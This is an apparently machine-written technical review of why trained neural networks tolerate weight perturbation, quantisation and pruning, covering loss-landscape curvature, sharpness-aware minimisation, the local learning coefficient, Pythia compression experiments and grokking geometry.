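# Why trained neural networks tolerate weight perturbation and compression: geometry, architecture or regularisation

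## How changes to the weights raise the loss, and three explanations of why they often do not

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes these numbers step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Large language models have billions of weights, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits. After training, engineers routinely round the weights to about 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels instead of 65,536, and the model often loses no more than a few points of accuracy on hard tests. Many networks also tolerate random noise in their weights, or the deletion of a good share of them. Researchers disagree about why networks tolerate these changes.

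The disagreement matters in practice because a developer who knew where the tolerance comes from could train for it. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, list model compression and adversarial attacks among the problems that depend on how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights. Hardware faults that flip a bit in memory can also change a weight. Compression is the most common case, since a model stored at 4 bits per weight needs about a quarter of the memory it needs at 16. But compression may also change properties that a developer tested beforehand. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, kept benchmark accuracy within normal run-to-run variation at as little as 3.3 bits per weight, depending on the model. Keeping the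 probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word) practically indistinguishable from the original took 5 to 6 bits. Between those figures, a model can keep its benchmark scores while some of its individual choices change. A developer who checks at full precision that a model refuses dangerous requests therefore cannot assume that a 4-bit copy will refuse them too.

### Kinds of weight perturbation

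A *weight perturbation* is any change δ to a network's trained weights w, which gives a network with weights w + δ. Both w and δ are vectors with one entry per weight. Compression methods differ in the δ they produce.

*Quantisation* rounds each weight to the nearest point of a coarse grid, so the error on a weight is at most half a grid step, provided the grid covers all the weights. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, so the error on a deleted weight is the weight itself with its sign reversed. *Low-rank truncation* works on a whole matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns (its singular directions), each multiplied by a strength (its singular value). Truncation keeps the strongest few and drops the rest, and the squared length of δ is the sum of the squares of the dropped strengths. δ can therefore be very small. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic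 Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a network in which a 113 by 512 matrix maps the last hidden layer to the outputs. A matrix built from only ten directions reproduced it with an error under 0.55% of its size.

The rise in loss also depends on the direction of δ. *Random* error adds independent noise to each weight, so it has no preferred direction. *Worst-case* error is the δ that raises the loss most among all those up to a given length. An attacker might search for it, but ordinary compression involves no such search. Compression produces *structured* error, which follows from the weights by a fixed rule and may or may not line up with the directions in which the loss is most sensitive. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) gives one measure of sharpness for random error and another for worst-case error, and both apply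 at any weights, whether or not training has reached a minimum. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in loss under Gaussian noise of a chosen scale, and worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a chosen distance.

*Tolerance* is how large a stated kind of perturbation can be before loss or accuracy worsens by a stated amount. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) measure tolerance to quantisation by fixing an acceptable rise in loss, 0.5 in their main experiments, and looking for the coarsest grid that stays within it. Both the kind of perturbation and the allowed worsening must be stated, because a network that tolerates noise well may tolerate pruning badly, and the ranking of two networks may depend on how much damage the experimenter allows.

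### The second-order expansion

The loss has a value for every setting of the weights, so one can picture it as a landscape with the trained network standing at one point. Close to that point, a Taylor expansion approximates the landscape by a slope and a curvature:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum of the loss the slopes are all zero, so the perturbation changes the loss by the last term alone, ½ δᵀHδ, which is half the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of weights.

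Suppose δ is independent noise with mean zero and variance s² on each weight. For two different weights the product δᵢδⱼ averages to zero, while each δᵢ² averages to s². Only the diagonal entries of H survive the averaging, and their sum is the trace:

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ s² × trace of H

Worst-case error needs a different calculation. H has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and along each one an eigenvalue gives the curvature. An error of length r does most harm when all of it points along the most curved direction:

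largest rise in loss ≈ ½ r² × largest eigenvalue of H

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, proved the matching result for training methods that penalise sharpness. For small perturbations, penalising sharpness averaged over directions favours minima with a low trace, and penalising sharpness in the worst direction favours minima with a low top eigenvalue. "Flat" and "sharp" therefore mean little without a named measure. Reparametrisation, which changes the weights but not the network's function, can alter either measure.

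The worst-case increase in loss can be far larger than the average increase. Noise on d weights has a squared length of about d × s², so at equal length the worst case exceeds the average case by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mean eigenvalue. A hypothetical network with a million weights, a trace of 10 and a largest eigenvalue of 2 has a mean eigenvalue of 0.00001, which makes the ratio 200,000. Random noise would barely raise this network's loss, but a short perturbation in at least one direction would raise it substantially.

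For structured error, the actual δ has to go into the formula. Deleting a single weight raises the loss by ½ Hᵢᵢwᵢ², so a small weight in a steep direction can matter more than a large weight in a flat one. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) therefore proposed using second derivatives instead of assuming that the smallest weights matter least. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) used every entry of the Hessian and reported that pruning by size often removes the wrong weights. *Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (2016) applied the same reasoning to rounding, multiplying each weight's squared error by that weight's second derivative.

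### Rounding error and the effect of one large weight

The variance s² in the formula depends on the grid. In the basic method, which Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, rounding to b bits places 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest weight of a group:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1)

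If a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two adjacent levels, its rounding error is uniform between minus half a step and plus half a step, with variance step²/12. *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the conditions for treating rounding as noise of this kind. Roughly, the distribution of the weights must be smooth on the scale of one step, and almost no weight may lie outside the grid. Clipping a weight that lies outside the grid causes a separate error, which can be much larger than half a step.

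Suppose a network has a Hessian trace of 10 and weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Four-bit rounding divides a range of 1 into 15 steps, so the step is 1/15, the error variance is about 0.00037, and the expected rise in loss is ½ × 10 × 0.00037, or about 0.0019. If a single weight instead has size 5 and the grid stretches to [−5, 5] to include it, the step is ten times as long, the variance is a hundred times as large, and the expected rise in loss is about 0.19. For a language model with loss in natural-log units, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, a standard score) would rise by 0.2% in the first case and about 20% in the second.

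| Hessian trace | Range of weights | Bits | Step | Error variance | Expected rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | [−0.5, 0.5] | 4 | 0.067 | 0.00037 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | [−5, 5] | 4 | 0.67 | 0.037 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | [−0.5, 0.5] | 4 | 0.067 | 0.00037 | 0.19 |
| 10 | [−5, 5] | 8 | 0.039 | 0.00013 | 0.0006 |

The rise in loss depends on both the curvature and the spread of the weights, whose effects multiply. A network with a hundred times the curvature but no oversized weight has the same rise of 0.19, so one cannot infer the curvature from the rise alone.

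A weight far larger than the rest is an *outlier*. *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (2026) derives the same square law in general form, showing that stretching the range by a factor of k multiplies the error variance on the ordinary weights by k². A milder form of the same error occurs whenever the grid fits the weights badly. Helcig and colleagues consider weights that run from −0.8 to 1.2 on a grid that must be symmetric about zero. The grid then covers −1.2 to 1.2, which is 1.2 times as wide as necessary, and the expected squared error in the layer's output rises by 44%. Engineers can avoid the problem in several ways, such as giving each small group of weights its own grid or storing the few outliers at higher precision. In the example above, storing the one large weight separately would bring the increase in loss back to about 0.0019 without changing the curvature.

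### How far the expansion can be trusted

Within limits it predicts real models well. Malinovskii and colleagues proved a version for perplexity, in which the total rise is the sum over layers of the squared relative error times a constant for that layer. The constant does not depend on the rounding method, but this independence requires a strong assumption that curvature within a layer is roughly the same in every direction once scaled by the size of the weights. Where this holds, the direction of the error does not matter, so structured error raises perplexity as much as random error of the same length. They found close agreement with measured perplexity between about 3 and 8 bits, and on Llama 3.1 8B they marked a limit below which the theorem no longer applied.

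In *Q-PACE*, Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues (2026) used the trace formula during training. They added Gaussian noise of several strengths to one layer at a time, measured the rise in loss, and took the slope as an estimate of half that layer's trace. From these slopes they predicted the effect of giving different layers different precision. For language models of 500 million weights, predicted error and final test loss correlated at 0.98. This is strong evidence that the formula ranks the options correctly, but weaker evidence that it predicts the absolute size of the rise in loss, because a correlation ignores scale. The models had also trained with rounding in place, so they could adapt to it.

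Sensitivity also varied considerably within a single model, which one Hessian trace for the whole network cannot show. In a 4-billion-weight model, Volkova and colleagues' method kept five of the six layers eligible for rounding in the final block at full precision, along with many of the key and value projections (parts of the attention mechanism, through which a model relates tokens to one another). *HAWQ-V2* (2019) had earlier reported large differences in average Hessian trace between blocks within each of two image classifiers, and assigned more bits to the blocks with larger traces.

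The expansion omits the slope term because it assumes that training reached a minimum, but *VisionMX* (2026) points out that pretraining does not guarantee this. *G²PTQ* (2026) adds that engineers usually evaluate compression on a small calibration set that differs from the training data, and weights at a minimum for one dataset may not be at a minimum for the other. Making the error smaller does not help much. *BARQ* (2026) bounds everything beyond the second order by a constant times the cube of the error's length, so those terms become negligible when the error is small. But the slope term shrinks only in proportion to the error, while the curvature term shrinks with its square, so the slope term dominates for very small errors. With random noise, the positive and negative contributions to the slope term cancel on average, so Malinovskii and colleagues do not assume a minimum when the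 rounding is unbiased. Pruning lacks this cancellation because it always pushes weights towards zero.

Large errors cause a different problem, because the loss further from the trained weights need not follow the curve fitted there. *VisionMX* mentions kinks in the loss, which arise where a unit of the network switches on or off. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that at very low bit-widths a layer-by-layer error measure may rank methods in the opposite order to full-model perplexity. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) constructs a two-weight example in which one grid point lies inside the low-loss region but the Hessian criterion selects a point outside it. The example proves that this failure is possible but does not show how common it is.

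Even the noise model becomes inaccurate when the grid is coarse enough. In the invented example with the outlier, the levels nearest zero are about −0.33 and 0.33, so every ordinary weight is rounded to one of them. If the ordinary weights are evenly spread, calculating the squared error directly gives an expected rise in loss of 0.14, compared with 0.19 from the formula. Along a direction with no curvature, the second-order term is zero however far the weights move, so higher-order terms determine the rise in loss.

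### Weight decay, grokking and the three explanations

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. It is a form of regularisation, which means any measure that steers training towards simpler solutions. Nanda and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, which takes 0.1% off each weight per step. At that rate, a weight halves in about 700 steps unless the slope of the loss counteracts the decay. Training therefore tends to settle where the pull towards zero balances the slope of the loss, which is another reason not to assume that the slope is zero.

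*Grokking* is generalisation that arrives suddenly, long after a network has fitted its training data. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got every training pair right but nearly all the others wrong. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. This did not happen without regularisation. Nanda and colleagues analysed the networks' internal computations and showed that a general method of addition had developed gradually before the jump in accuracy, which came while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

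Grokking is useful here because one network passes through two solutions that fit the training data equally well, so any difference in tolerance between them must come from something other than training accuracy. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026) reports large changes in the curvature of the loss before grokking, and compares 12 runs that grokked with 12 that only memorised. However, the runs that grokked had a weight decay of 1 and the others had none, so geometry and regularisation changed together, which makes their effects on tolerance hard to separate.

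The geometric explanation is that training moves the weights into a region where the loss rises slowly in most directions, so most perturbations raise it only slightly. The architectural explanation is that the network's design limits the damage, for instance through spare capacity or through skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unaltered. The third explanation is that tolerance comes from regularisation and training settings, such as weight decay and the learning rate. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports smaller quantisation error at higher learning rates among models with similar validation loss.

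The three explanations can overlap, because geometry may be how the other two act. A skip connection or weight decay, for example, could make a network tolerant by flattening the loss around its weights. But under the rounding formula, a training setting could also help without changing the curvature, by preventing outliers and so making the rounding error smaller.

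## The geometric explanation: flat and degenerate regions of the loss landscape

If the loss stays low over a wide region around the trained weights, a rough copy of those weights still lies inside the region and works. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, measured in bits how precisely the weights must be specified. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where all weight settings give similarly small error and compute nearly the same function.

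### Flat regions need fewer bits

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber placed an axis-aligned box around the trained weights. Half the box's width along weight i, Δᵢ, is the precision to which that weight must be specified. As long as no weight moves by more than its own Δᵢ, the network's outputs stay within a small fixed distance of their original values.

The bits come from repeated halving. Take the full range of values that a weight may have, cut it in half, write one bit to record which half contains the weight, and go on until the remaining interval fits inside wᵢ ± Δᵢ. A weight between −1 and 1 takes at most 3 bits if Δ is 0.25, and at most 7 bits if Δ is 1/64. Apart from a constant, the total is

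bits ≈ −Σ log₂ Δᵢ

Doubling the error that one weight can bear therefore saves one bit, and the box with the largest volume has the shortest description.

They aimed to improve prediction on new data and did not test rounding. They relied on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. One of their experiments bears on pruning. They trained ten networks with 20 hidden units each on a noisy two-class problem, adding a term to the error that rewards large boxes. One hidden unit is enough for this problem, and the trained networks used only one. The other 19 had outputs near zero, so deleting them would have barely increased the error. Ordinary training did not produce this result. The one active unit had an input weight of 30 or −30, the largest size allowed, so a flat minimum in this sense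 need not have the small weights that weight decay produces.

The bit count also differs from practical compression because it lets each weight have its own precision. Ordinary rounding uses the same step for all the weights in a group, so an outlier such as the weight of 30 would coarsen the grid for the rest, however flat the region is in other directions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted that boxes parallel to the axes may underestimate a region's volume, as happens when a long valley runs diagonally.

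A larger gap is that the argument explains why a flat network would be tolerant but not why ordinary training would produce a flat network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber doubted that it does. They considered training from several random starts and keeping the flattest result, but rejected the idea because, they argued, steepest descent moves away from flat areas. So the geometric explanation needs more evidence, either from experiments that deliberately make networks flatter or from a reason why training should end in large low-loss regions.

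### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) is the usual way to make a network flatter on purpose. Ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights w. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + δ) over all δ of length at most ρ

Finding the true maximum at every step would be too slow, so SAM approximates it with one move uphill:

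1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ straight uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step using the gradient from the uphill point.

The gradient at the uphill point is roughly g + ρHg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient at w and H is the Hessian. The second term is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM reduces the gradient norm as well as the loss.

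This can change which solution is preferred. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100 in its steepest direction, while another has a loss of 0.02 and a curvature of 1. The sharp minimum has the lower ordinary training loss. But the highest loss within ρ = 0.05 is ½ × 100 × 0.05², or 0.125, at the sharp minimum and about 0.021 at the flat one, so the flat minimum has the lower SAM objective. SAM requires a second gradient computation at every step.

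### Experiments that make networks flatter

Researchers can use SAM to vary flatness experimentally. They train the same architecture on the same data with and without SAM, compress both networks, and compare the damage. Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022), in *Train Flat, Then Compress*, did this with BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in masked words. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eight standard language tasks and one question-answering task, using either Adam, a standard optimiser, or SAM on top of Adam. They also measured the largest rise in loss within a small neighbourhood of each solution, which confirmed that SAM had produced flatter solutions.

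In the cleanest test of tolerance, they rounded the 32-bit weights to 8 bits without further training. The SAM models kept higher scores, which varied less between three random seeds. Eight bits is a mild perturbation, so the result may not carry over to 3 or 4 bits.

Na and colleagues pruned models by repeating a cycle: train, delete the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values before fine-tuning, and train again. SAM outperformed Adam on all nine tasks at matched levels of pruning. With 90% of the weights deleted, SAM scored 85.4% on recognising duplicate questions and Adam scored 83.0%, although the two had been only 0.1 points apart before pruning. The advantage was often smaller. On question answering, SAM led by 0.9 points after pruning but had already led by 0.7 before it. When the remaining weights kept their trained values instead of being reset, SAM's lead on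 duplicate questions fell to 0.2 points, and it scored slightly below Adam on two of the smaller tasks.

These experiments test tolerance only loosely, because retraining lets the network repair the damage after each deletion. Part of the benefit also came from SAM's effect on which weights were kept. Na and colleagues took the sets of weights that survived under SAM, reset them, and trained them with plain Adam. These networks tended to outperform those whose surviving weights had been selected using Adam. A flat region around the final weights cannot explain this difference, because Adam did the final training in both cases.

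They also tried to flatten the solution by averaging the weights from several points along a training run. Weight averaging reached 87.7% on the duplicate-question task at 90% pruning, and it beat Adam on all eight language tasks they tested it on. Since two different flattening methods gave similar benefits, a side effect of SAM is less likely to be responsible. Na and colleagues still declined to make strong claims about flat minima in general.

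Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built flatness into pruning. Their method searches for weights that have at most a chosen number of nonzero entries and whose worst nearby loss is as low as possible. Checking every choice of entries is infeasible, so the method trains a full set of weights and keeps a sparse copy in which only the largest entries are nonzero. Each training step combines a SAM step with a pull towards the sparse copy. At regular intervals the method updates the copy and adds the remaining gap between the two sets to a running correction, which strengthens the pull where the gap persists. At the end it deletes all but the largest weights. The others should be close to zero by then, so deleting them is a small perturbation.

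Lee and colleagues tested SAFE on small image classifiers, three runs per setting, without retraining after the deletion. They only recomputed the statistics that the normalisation layers use. The natural comparison is ADMM, which uses the same two sets of weights but no SAM. Gradual magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights bit by bit during training, is a further baseline. The accuracies were:

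| Network and dataset | Weights deleted | Gradual pruning | ADMM | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 90.6% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 92.9% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 71.7% | 70.9% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 42.9% | 12.3% | 51.5% |

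SAFE won every comparison in the table, and its lead grew with the share of weights deleted, as one would expect if flatness helps a network survive deletion. But flatness was probably not the only difference between SAFE and ADMM. Lee and colleagues tuned SAFE and gradually increased its pull towards sparsity, while they ran the rival methods from their official code at default settings. When they held the pull constant, SAFE's accuracy on ResNet-20 with 95% of the weights deleted fell from 92.6% to 90.8%, compared with 90.0% for ADMM and 91.8% for gradual pruning. Most of SAFE's lead over ADMM in that setting therefore depended on increasing the pull gradually.

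SAM can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to pruning. Lee and colleagues corrupted a quarter of the training labels and found SAFE 13.6 points ahead of ADMM with 70% of the weights deleted and 12.2 points ahead with 95% deleted. Because this large lead did not grow with pruning, it looks like better learning from bad labels rather than greater tolerance of pruning. They measured flatness only on a small network for handwritten digits, where SAFE's largest Hessian eigenvalue was lower than ADMM's, and not on the image classifiers in the table.

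The results on language models were mixed. With half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B deleted, perplexity on a standard text set rose from 5.47 to 6.78 under SAFE and to 6.87 under ALPS, a competing method based on ADMM. On a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights, SAFE did worse than ALPS, at 9.59 against 9.05. A version called SAFE⁺ beat all the competing methods on both models, but it also ranks weights by the size of the signals they multiply, so its gains cannot be attributed to flatness alone. These runs used no weight decay, so weight decay during pruning did not cause the gains.

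SAM does not protect a network against a badly chosen pruning procedure. Lee and colleagues combined SAM with repeated magnitude pruning on ResNet-20 until 95% of the weights were deleted. Accuracy was 80.3% when the share deleted rose linearly and 92.5% when it rose along a cubic curve. Together, the interventions make it likely that flattening a network helps it survive compression, though the benefit is often small and depends heavily on the method.

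### Degenerate regions and the local learning coefficient

SAM and the Hessian both describe how steeply the loss rises. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the volume of the low-loss region instead. The two measures can differ greatly because large networks have many directions in which the loss hardly changes.

Let V(e) be the volume of all weights near the trained ones whose loss is at most e above the minimum. As e shrinks towards zero, the volume follows a law of the form

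V(e) ≈ c · eᵏ · (log 1/e)ᵐ⁻¹

The exponent k is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly as the permitted rise in loss gets smaller, so many nearby weight settings are almost as good as the trained one.

Three losses with two weights, each between −1 and 1, illustrate the exponent. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √e and area πe, so the LLC is 1. For the valley w₁², the weight w₂ is redundant, so the region is a strip of width 2√e and length 2. Its area is 4√e, and the LLC is ½. For the cross w₁²w₂², the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. The low-loss region is where |w₁w₂| ≤ √e, and its area is 4√e × (1 + ½ log(1/e)). The LLC is again ½, but the multiplicity is 2, which adds the logarithmic factor.

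| Loss | LLC | Share of all settings within e = 0.01 | Share within e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| Valley, w₁² | ½ | 10% | 1% |
| Cross, w₁²w₂² | ½, with a logarithmic factor | 33% | 5.6% |

At the centre of the cross the Hessian is zero, as it would be if the loss were zero everywhere, so the second-order expansion predicts no rise in loss in any direction. The loss does stay flat along the two axes, but along the diagonals it rises with the fourth power of the distance from the centre.

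Curvature changes only the constant c. Making the valley a hundred times as steep, so that the loss is 100w₁², cuts its area to a tenth but keeps the exponent at ½. At e = 0.0001 this steep valley still holds about 13 times as many good settings as the bowl, and the ratio grows as e shrinks. In a network with d weights and no degeneracy, the LLC is d/2 whatever the curvature. Degeneracy can make it much lower, and with millions of weights a change in the exponent can outweigh almost any change in steepness. A common objection to curvature is that reparametrisation can alter it at will. This objection does not apply to the LLC, because rescaling the weights also changes only c.

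### The theorem on description length

Urdshals and colleagues used the volume law to extend Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit-counting to degenerate networks. Their theorem concerns a two-part code. After agreeing on an architecture with the receiver, the sender transmits a description of one trained network, then the data, encoded using that network's predictions. Better predictions shorten the second part. The code's excess length is its total length minus the length the data would have if both parties already knew the true probabilities.

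They proved that, for n independent examples, a two-part code exists whose cost is

k log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. Here k and m are the exponent and the multiplicity from the volume law, for the network that matches the true probabilities.

The proof covers the space of possible predictions with a finite set of representatives, so that every network lies within a small error e of one of them. A representative that corresponds to a large volume of weights gets a short code word, of length log(total volume / V(e)). A smaller e gives better predictions but needs longer code words, and once e is about 1/n, n examples are too few to distinguish neighbouring representatives. Putting e = 1/n into the volume law gives the formula. With a million examples, the leading terms are about 20 bits for the bowl, 10 for the valley and 6 for the cross.

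The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, that the examples are independent, and that no probability comes arbitrarily close to zero. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, though they argue that one can treat whole chunks of training text as independent examples.

### Why ordinary rounding is a different code

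Unlike rounding, the code in the theorem can allocate bits wherever they matter. The table below shows how much difference this makes in the two-weight examples, giving the total bits needed to keep the rise in loss under 0.0001. The ideal code uses log₂(total area / low-loss area) bits. Equal rounding gives both weights the same grid, fine enough that even the largest rounding errors keep the rise in loss within the limit.

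| Loss | Ideal code | Equal rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | 13.6 bits | 14.3 bits |
| Steep valley, 100w₁² | 10.0 bits | 19.9 bits |

The steep valley is easier to compress than the bowl under the ideal code but harder under equal rounding, which wastes ten bits on a weight that does not matter. The steep valley also tolerates random noise less well. Noise of variance s² on each weight raises the loss by 100s² in the steep valley and by 2s² in the bowl. A minimum with more low-loss volume can therefore be less tolerant of a given perturbation.

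Urdshals and colleagues connect the theorem to rounding with a less formal argument. Rounding to a grid of spacing h is safe if the whole grid cell around the trained weights lies inside the low-loss region. They replace this with the weaker condition that the cell's volume, which is proportional to hᵈ for d weights, is no larger than V(e). Solving for the spacing gives

bits per weight ≈ (LLC / d) × log₂(1/e)

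A long thin region, such as the steep valley, can have a large volume without having room for a square cell, and the substitution loses this distinction. The formula also gives implausibly small results. LLC estimates for real language models are in the hundreds, while the models have millions or billions of weights. For an LLC of 300, 14 million weights and a permitted rise of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00002 bits per weight, which is too few to store a working language model. Either the estimates are far too low, or the number of bits a model needs depends mainly on terms the formula leaves out, including the constant c, which depends on curvature.

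### The Pythia experiments

If the informal argument is right, networks with a higher LLC should need finer grids. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved at many points in training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and copies from training steps 2,000 to 90,000, leaving out later copies because the original training runs appeared unstable.

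For quantisation, they rounded all the weights to an evenly spaced grid from −M to M, moving any weight outside that range to the nearest end, and chose M to minimise the loss after rounding. They recorded the smallest number of grid levels that kept the rise in loss within their limit of 0.5. This limit is generous, since a rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by about 1.65.

To estimate the LLC, they started at the trained weights and took a series of small, noisy training steps. The loss and an added penalty on distance kept the weights near the start. If the probability of reaching a network with loss rise r is proportional to the available volume times exp(−30r), the volume law implies an average rise of about LLC/30, so multiplying the measured average by 30 estimates the LLC. For each copy, they ran four series of 200 steps for models under a billion weights, or four series of 100 steps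 for larger ones.

Within each model, the number of grid levels rose with the estimated LLC, almost linearly over a large range of training steps. After Urdshals and colleagues excluded some copies that did not follow the line, the linear fits explained at least 98% of the variation. The informal argument instead predicts a linear relation between the LLC and the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. These two relations are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, so the good fit supports a close relation but does not confirm the formula. Changing the permitted rise barely changed the shape of the curves. When the team stretched the grid to the largest weight instead of choosing M to minimise the loss, the number of levels still rose with the LLC, but the linear fits were worse.

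Other kinds of perturbation gave less regular results. With low-rank truncation, models with a higher LLC mostly had to keep more of their parameters, but the curve for the 6.9-billion-weight model went flat late in training. When noise was proportional to the size of each weight, models with a higher LLC tolerated less of it, roughly as predicted. Noise of equal size on every weight did not follow a simple pattern. This is a problem for the theory, because the volume used to define the LLC treats a change of a given size equally for every weight. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that changes in the size of the weights during training interfered. They also tested pruning by deleting randomly chosen attention heads and retraining for 1,000 steps, but the loss curves were too jagged to compare with the LLC.

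The estimates should be treated with caution. Tests on deep linear networks, where theory gives the true LLC, show that the method can be accurate. For large transformers, no true values are available, and the estimates change with the settings. An estimate of 100 also means that the sampled networks' loss was on average 3.3 (100/30) higher than the trained network's, while the volume law describes only very small rises. With rises this large, the estimate is close to a direct measurement of how much the loss increases when the weights move, so it would be expected to correlate with the damage from rounding.

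A common cause could also produce the correlation. Both the LLC and the number of grid levels rose during training, and when Urdshals and colleagues plotted the levels against the training step, the curves had much the same shape. Anything else that grows steadily during training, such as the size of the weights or the number of outliers, could fit about as well. They compared copies only within each model, because the estimation settings differed between models, so in their data the LLC never varies while the amount of training stays fixed.

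Between steps 2,000 and 90,000, training also made the Pythia models less degenerate and less tolerant of rounding, which goes against the simplest form of the geometric explanation. Singular learning theory can account for this. The total code length for n examples is about n times the loss at a minimum plus its LLC times log n, so as the data grows, a more complex solution with lower loss can come to give the shorter code. For example, a minimum with loss 0.10 and LLC 50 gives a shorter code than one with loss 0.09 and LLC 200 until there are about 182,000 examples. On this account, training ends in the most degenerate region that can reach a given loss, and the required loss keeps falling. The mathematics covers Bayesian learning, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. Researchers have observed the same pattern in experiments with gradient descent but have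 not proved that it holds there.

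## The claim that grokking reorganises the geometry and so makes networks robust

In the Pythia runs, training made language models harder to compress. Yongzhong Xu suggested in February 2026 that grokking has the opposite effect. Xu was studying how the curvature of the loss changes before a network generalises. He proposed that this reorganisation of the landscape may partly explain why networks tolerate compression, so architecture and regularisation need not explain all of it. Xu makes the suggestion cautiously, in a few paragraphs of a paper about something else. If it is right, tolerance should appear at a known moment in training while the architecture stays fixed, which would be strong evidence for the geometric explanation.

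### How Xu measured the geometry

Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97. The transformers eventually generalised on four of them (a + b, a − b, a × b and a² + b²) but not on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Xu trained on each operation with a weight decay of 1 and with none, using three random seeds per setting, for a total of 36 runs.

To describe the path of the weights, Xu saved copies during training and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out most. If θ(t) is the vector of weights at step t, the analysis approximates the movement since the start by a few fixed directions b₁, …, b_K:

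θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ c₁(t)b₁ + … + c_K(t)b_K

The *execution manifold* is the subspace that these K directions span. Xu used 24 directions, taken from the attention weights, and found similar results with 16 and 32. In the runs that grokked, one direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance in the attention weights' movement.

That figure is less remarkable than it sounds, because even a long random walk in many dimensions, with no preferred direction, has about 61% of its variance along its first principal component. The share is 81% if variance is measured from the starting point instead of the average position. Xu found that the runs exceeded a null model, but a path dominated by one direction is still weak evidence that learning needs only one direction.

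The second measurement concerns curvature. Computing a full Hessian for 290,000 weights is impractical, so Xu used the *commutator defect*, which Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, had defined as follows:

1. Draw two batches of training examples, A and B.
2. From the current weights, take a gradient step on A and then one on B, ending at θ_AB.
3. Go back, take the steps in the opposite order, and end at θ_BA.
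4. Divide the distance between the two end points by the product of the lengths of the two first steps.

With learning rate η and batch gradients g_A and g_B, this gives

δ = θ_AB − θ_BA, and D = ‖δ‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

If the loss were linear, each batch's gradient would be the same before and after the step on the other batch, so the order would not matter and D would be zero. With curvature, the first step changes the gradient used in the second. To leading order, δ is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two batches and H_A and H_B are the Hessians.

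The defect therefore measures curvature relative to the size of the gradients, so either the defect or the curvature can change without the other. For example, if a single weight starts at 0 and two batches have losses ½h(w − a)² and ½h(w + a)², both losses have curvature h, and their minima lie at a and −a. The four steps give an end-point gap of 2η²h²a and first steps of length ηha, so D = 2/a, which does not depend on h. Multiplying h by 100 leaves the defect unchanged, while moving the minima from ±1 to ±0.01 raises it from 2 to 200. Once a network has memorised its training data, its gradients become small, so a rising defect need not mean rising curvature.

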